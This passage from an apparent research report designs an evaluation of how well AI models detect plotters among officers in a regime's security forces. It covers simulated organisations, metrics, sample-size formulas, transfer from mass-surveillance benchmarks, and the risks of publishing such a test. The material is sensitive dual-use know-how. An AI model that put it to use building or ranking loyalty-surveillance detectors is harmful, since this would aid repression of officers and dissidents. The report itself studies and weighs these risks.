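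*Calibration at very low base rates.* A detector is well calibrated if, among the people it rates 10% likely to be plotters, about one in ten is. Most tests can't check this for officers because the people sought are far more common in the tests than plotters are among officers. About half the people were guilty in most of the specific-incident polygraph studies, and more than 20% were guilty in almost all of them. Gelman and colleagues deliberately used a rate of 1% in their insider test, which is still 20 times the 0.05% in the worked comparison.

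Detectors can perform about equally at a lenient threshold and differently at a strict one. When Lermen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the final check, recall at 90% precision was 55.0% with low reasoning effort and 54.2% with high effort. At 99% precision, recall was 36.0% with low effort and 45.1% with high effort. Elkan's formula can convert precision from one base rate to another, but the evaluator still has to measure false alarms among officers at a strict threshold.

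*Gain from personnel files.* Public tests include nothing like a service record, so they cannot measure how much personnel files improve detection. Even agencies that have held such files for decades have not measured what each method adds. The National Research Council's committee found essentially no evidence on whether the polygraph improves on what other methods can predict. Files could also make detection worse, for example if a detector flags the wrong person because of an old disciplinary offence.

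### A separate assessment

An evaluator could build a test of these five measures largely from parts that already exist. The sizes in this design are illustrative.

The base is a simulated organisation with fixed ground truth, built the same way as OrgForge-IT. Each organisation might have 1,000 staff. Some would contain a plot by ten people, and others no plot. Many of both kinds would include an innocent group that wants privacy, such as colleagues who plan to leave and start a company. Without such groups, a detector could score well by reporting any cluster of people who talk among themselves.

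One more control would catch mistakes in the simulation. The program would randomly pick a few officers to refuse an order on the final day, without putting any sign of this in the earlier records. If a detector still finds these officers more often than chance, the records must contain an accidental clue, and the evaluator should remove it before trusting any other score.

The plotters need a real reason to hide. Human participants should play at least some of them, because a language model playing a cautious plotter is limited to the hiding methods it can generate. The evaluator would instruct the participants to conceal the plot, pay them more if it stays hidden, and recruit some with professional training. The remaining runs could usefully copy Ferrel's simulation, in which the same starting number always selects the same insider, so that a researcher can compare that insider's behavior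 with and without instructions to hide.

Each detector would examine every organisation twice, once with messages and computer logs alone and once with invented personnel files added. Nothing would carry over from the first session to the second. In each session, the detector could name at most 20 of the 1,000 staff for investigation. Without this limit, a detector could find most of its targets by naming almost everyone, as Llama 3.3 70B came close to doing in OrgForge-IT.

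An experienced human team would work unaided on some of the same organisations, with the same records and the same limit on how many people it could name. Another team would do the same with an AI system's help. A detector that finds 60% of plots adds little to a team that finds 60% unaided, unless the detector is much faster.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Plot recall | Share of plots in which the detector names at least three members |
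| Member recall | Share of all plotters named |
| False referrals | Innocent people named per 1,000 staff |
| False plots | Share of plot-free organisations in which the detector reports a plot |
| Delay | Share of plots found within 7, 14 and 30 days of the first joint act |
| File gain | Plot recall with personnel files minus plot recall without them |
| Uplift | Plot recall of the assisted team minus that of the unassisted team |

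Average detection delay would be a misleading metric. Suppose one detector finds nine plots out of ten after an average of 20 days, and another finds two out of ten after an average of three days. The second has the better average because the eight plots it missed are left out of it. Reporting the share of all plots found by each date avoids this problem.

The evaluator would use models that don't refuse, or count refusals separately, and repeat some runs with differently worded instructions. The score should depend on whom a detector names, so that a model is not penalized for describing the evidence in its own words.

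### How many simulated plots the test needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate the share of plots that a detector finds. If the true share is p and the acceptable margin of error is w either way, a 95% confidence interval requires roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ w²

independent plots. With p at 50% and w at 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, which rounds up to 97.

| Margin of error | Plots needed if recall is 50% | Plots needed if recall is 80% |
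|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 25 | 16 |
| ±10 points | 97 | 62 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 246 |

The formula is only approximate for the small numbers in the first row. The evaluator doesn't know the recall in advance, and 50% is the worst case, so about 100 plots is a sensible minimum.

It is tempting to count plotters instead, since ten plots of ten people already contain 100 of them. But members of one plot tend to be caught or missed together. The effective number of independent plotters is

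effective number = plotters ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of members per plot and r is the correlation between their fates, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With m at 10 and r at 0.5, the 100 plotters carry as much information as about 18 independent ones. The margin of error on member recall is then about 23 points, and an evaluator who treated the plotters as independent would report 10.

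Testing whether concealment reduces recall requires a separate sample-size calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 60%, the evaluator needs about 80 plots with concealment and 80 without. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% takes about 290 of each. Running the same organisation both ways should reduce these numbers, because the two runs differ only in the concealment.

Testing a hundred plots, each with and without concealment and each with and without files, takes 400 sessions per detector, which is feasible for software. A human team that needed a week per session would take almost eight years, and would remember the organisations it had already seen. Thirty organisations is more realistic for the human baseline, though the margin of error would be about 18 points and several teams would have to share the work.

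Measuring the false-alarm rate requires testing many innocent people. At a base rate of 0.05% and a recall of 80%, half the people a detector names will be plotters only if its false-positive rate is about 0.04%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, evaluators would have to run the detector on about 7,500 innocent people without it naming any of them. Eight simulated organisations with 1,000 staff each and no plots would provide enough people. But they would all come from the same simulator, so the result would be precise for simulated officers and might still be wrong for real ones.

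### The experiment that would settle transfer

The verdicts in the transfer table are judgements based on indirect evidence. An evaluator could check them by scoring the same models on a mass-surveillance test and the loyalty test and comparing the results. Both tests should use the same simulator, tools and computing budget, so that the main difference is the people being monitored.

The public version might be a simulated town of 100,000 with a few hundred protest organisers. The evaluator would then turn it into the officers' version in stages:

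1. Shrink the group from 100,000 people to 1,000.
2. Make its members colleagues who share an employer and a workplace.
3. Add personnel files.
4. Give the people sought training and a reason to hide.
5. Replace separate individuals with a plot.

If the ranking of models holds until stage 4 and then breaks, trained adversaries are probably why separate testing is needed. Patel and colleagues suggest a similar progression, from new examples of the same kind, to a subject the systems were not ranked on, and then to deliberately altered examples.

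They would also consider worries about transfer largely moot if the rank correlation between the original test and the new conditions is 0.85 or more. If the worry is real, they would expect the top three systems to drop out of the top five in at least 10% of trials. An evaluator should set such thresholds before seeing any results, as Ferrel did with his predictions, which he locked in a document before the first run.

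The number of models limits what the experiment can show. If 20 models give a correlation of 0.70, the 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.87, which doesn't rule out 0.85. With 40 models, the interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.83, which rules it out.

Noise in the tests also lowers the correlation. The evaluator can estimate the noise by splitting each test in half and checking how well the two halves agree. The corrected figure is

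corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(agreement within test 1 × agreement within test 2)

If the two tests agree with themselves at 0.80 and 0.90, an observed 0.70 corresponds to about 0.82 without the noise.

To show that scores transfer, and not just that they correlate, the evaluator would work out a conversion from public recall to officer recall on most of the models, then use it to predict the officer recall of the rest. If the predictions are usually within 10 points, a rule with a cut-off could rely on the public test.

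When the two rankings disagree, *SSP-Bench* (2026) recommends investigating why. If the disagreement is concentrated in particular kinds of question, the fault probably lies in how the benchmark was built. For instance, if the rankings disagree only in runs with personnel files, the invented files might be unrealistic. If the disagreement is spread evenly across question types, the models themselves probably differ.

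### General ability as a shortcut

Assessing loyalty monitoring and mass surveillance separately would be unnecessary if general ability decided both scores. None of the benchmark studies cited here makes this argument about surveillance, but their data give it support. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and the correlation was nearly as high across categories such as maths and coding as within them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise finds that one number per model predicts most benchmark scores well.

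A specialised test can turn out to measure mostly general ability. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examines 12 tests of how well models understand the physical world. Ranking models by the main pattern in their scores gave almost the same order as general tests did, with a correlation of 0.952. A loyalty test might do the same, in which case an evaluator would have spent a great deal of money on a ranking that general tests already provide.

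Other findings weaken the argument. Epoch warns that benchmarks will agree more when they compare models from many years, because a 2019 model ranks below a 2025 model on almost anything. Regulators care more about differences among this year's models, where agreement may be lower. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation they shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor.

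Zhu then tested whether several factors predict a model's score on an unseen work benchmark better than one. Several factors did modestly better with the best-fitting statistical methods, but worse with another family of methods. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate ability. For loyalty monitoring, this probably means that general ability will rank models from different years fairly well and close competitors poorly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller second pattern, common in Claude models, of doing well on tasks that require independent action and badly on vision and maths. Searching an organisation's records requires independent action.

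The transfer experiment can settle this if the evaluator also collects general benchmark scores. The useful figure is the *partial correlation*, which measures how far two tests agree after removing what general ability explains:

partial correlation = (a − b × c) ÷ √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Here a is the correlation between the public and loyalty tests, and b and c are their correlations with general ability. If a is 0.75, b is 0.85 and c is 0.80, the partial correlation between the two tests, with general ability held constant, is only 0.22. The public test would then add little to a general benchmark for predicting the ranking on the loyalty test. Setting cut-offs would still require the loyalty test.

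### Whether simulated disloyalty resembles the real thing

According to Flynt, the ranking of models may change with the size of the simulated company and the number of insiders, so results from one simulation may not hold in another. Polygraph experiments have also differed from the situations they imitate. Among the laboratory studies of specific incidents that the National Research Council's committee reviewed, only one gave participants a stake that mattered outside the experiment, and it was too small to be useful. Paying participants to hide the truth makes these experiments more realistic, but it doesn't reproduce the fear of prison.

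This objection is strong against claims such as "this model finds 60% of real plots" but weaker against comparisons. If files raise recall by 20 points for every model in several differently built simulations, the gain is unlikely to come from the quirks of one simulation. An evaluator can also compare parts of a simulation with real data, such as its pattern of messages with a real company's emails, and discard the simulation if the two differ too much. Inserting staged misconduct into real records gives a second check.

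Even a realistic simulation could not show whether a detector predicts refusals, because its designer would have to invent the rule connecting, say, complaints with refusals, as CERT's designers did for job satisfaction. The committee found a similar problem in agencies' use of the polygraph on job applicants. Examiners inferred future conduct, such as leaking secrets, from past conduct of a different kind, such as drug use, and the committee found no explicit, plausible theory linking the two. The proposed design therefore uses refusals only as a control.

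### Data and investigators as the real limit

A regime might lack good records or willing investigators more than it lacks a good model. The careless checking in Xinjiang shows how much can depend on the staff, and an army that keeps poor files can't benefit much from software that analyzes them. On this view, evaluators should study access to data rather than the models.

The proposed assessment can test part of this claim. Suppose the weakest model finds 40% of plots without personnel files and 80% with them, while the strongest finds 60% and 85%. The files add 40 points for the weakest model and 25 for the strongest, but once a ruler has the files, switching from the weakest model to the strongest adds only five. Restricting the best model would then achieve little, and laws on who may combine personnel records would matter more. If better models added much more than the files did, restrictions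 on models would matter more.

The objection will also weaken over time if models can do more of the checking, because a shortage of investigators will then limit a ruler less. People's willingness to act on the results, by arresting or dismissing a colleague, is harder to replace, and no test of a detector can measure it.

### The risk of publishing the test

Lermen and colleagues faced this problem with account linking. They decided the benefits of publishing outweighed the added risk, because anyone moderately skilled could already do the same with available models and because users and platforms needed a warning. They still withheld their code and processed data. They also doubted that refusals would stop misuse, since their method consists of ordinary-looking steps such as summarising, searching and ranking.

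A loyalty test is riskier than a mass surveillance test in one respect, because it could give security agencies data they lack. A regime could use a realistic organisation with trained plotters and a complete record of who is plotting to train a detector as easily as an evaluator could use it to test one. A public ranking of models by skill at finding plotters would also show regimes which model to buy.

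If everything were withheld, outsiders could not check a result that leads to restrictions on a company's product, and the field, like the polygraph agencies, would rely on accuracy that nobody else can examine. Flynt and Ferrel have already released their simulators. A reasonable compromise is to publish the design, the sample sizes and the answer to the transfer question, while a few independent evaluators hold the scenarios, the participants' records and the scores of individual models. Keeping the scenarios private also protects the test, because models that had seen the answers in training would score too well.
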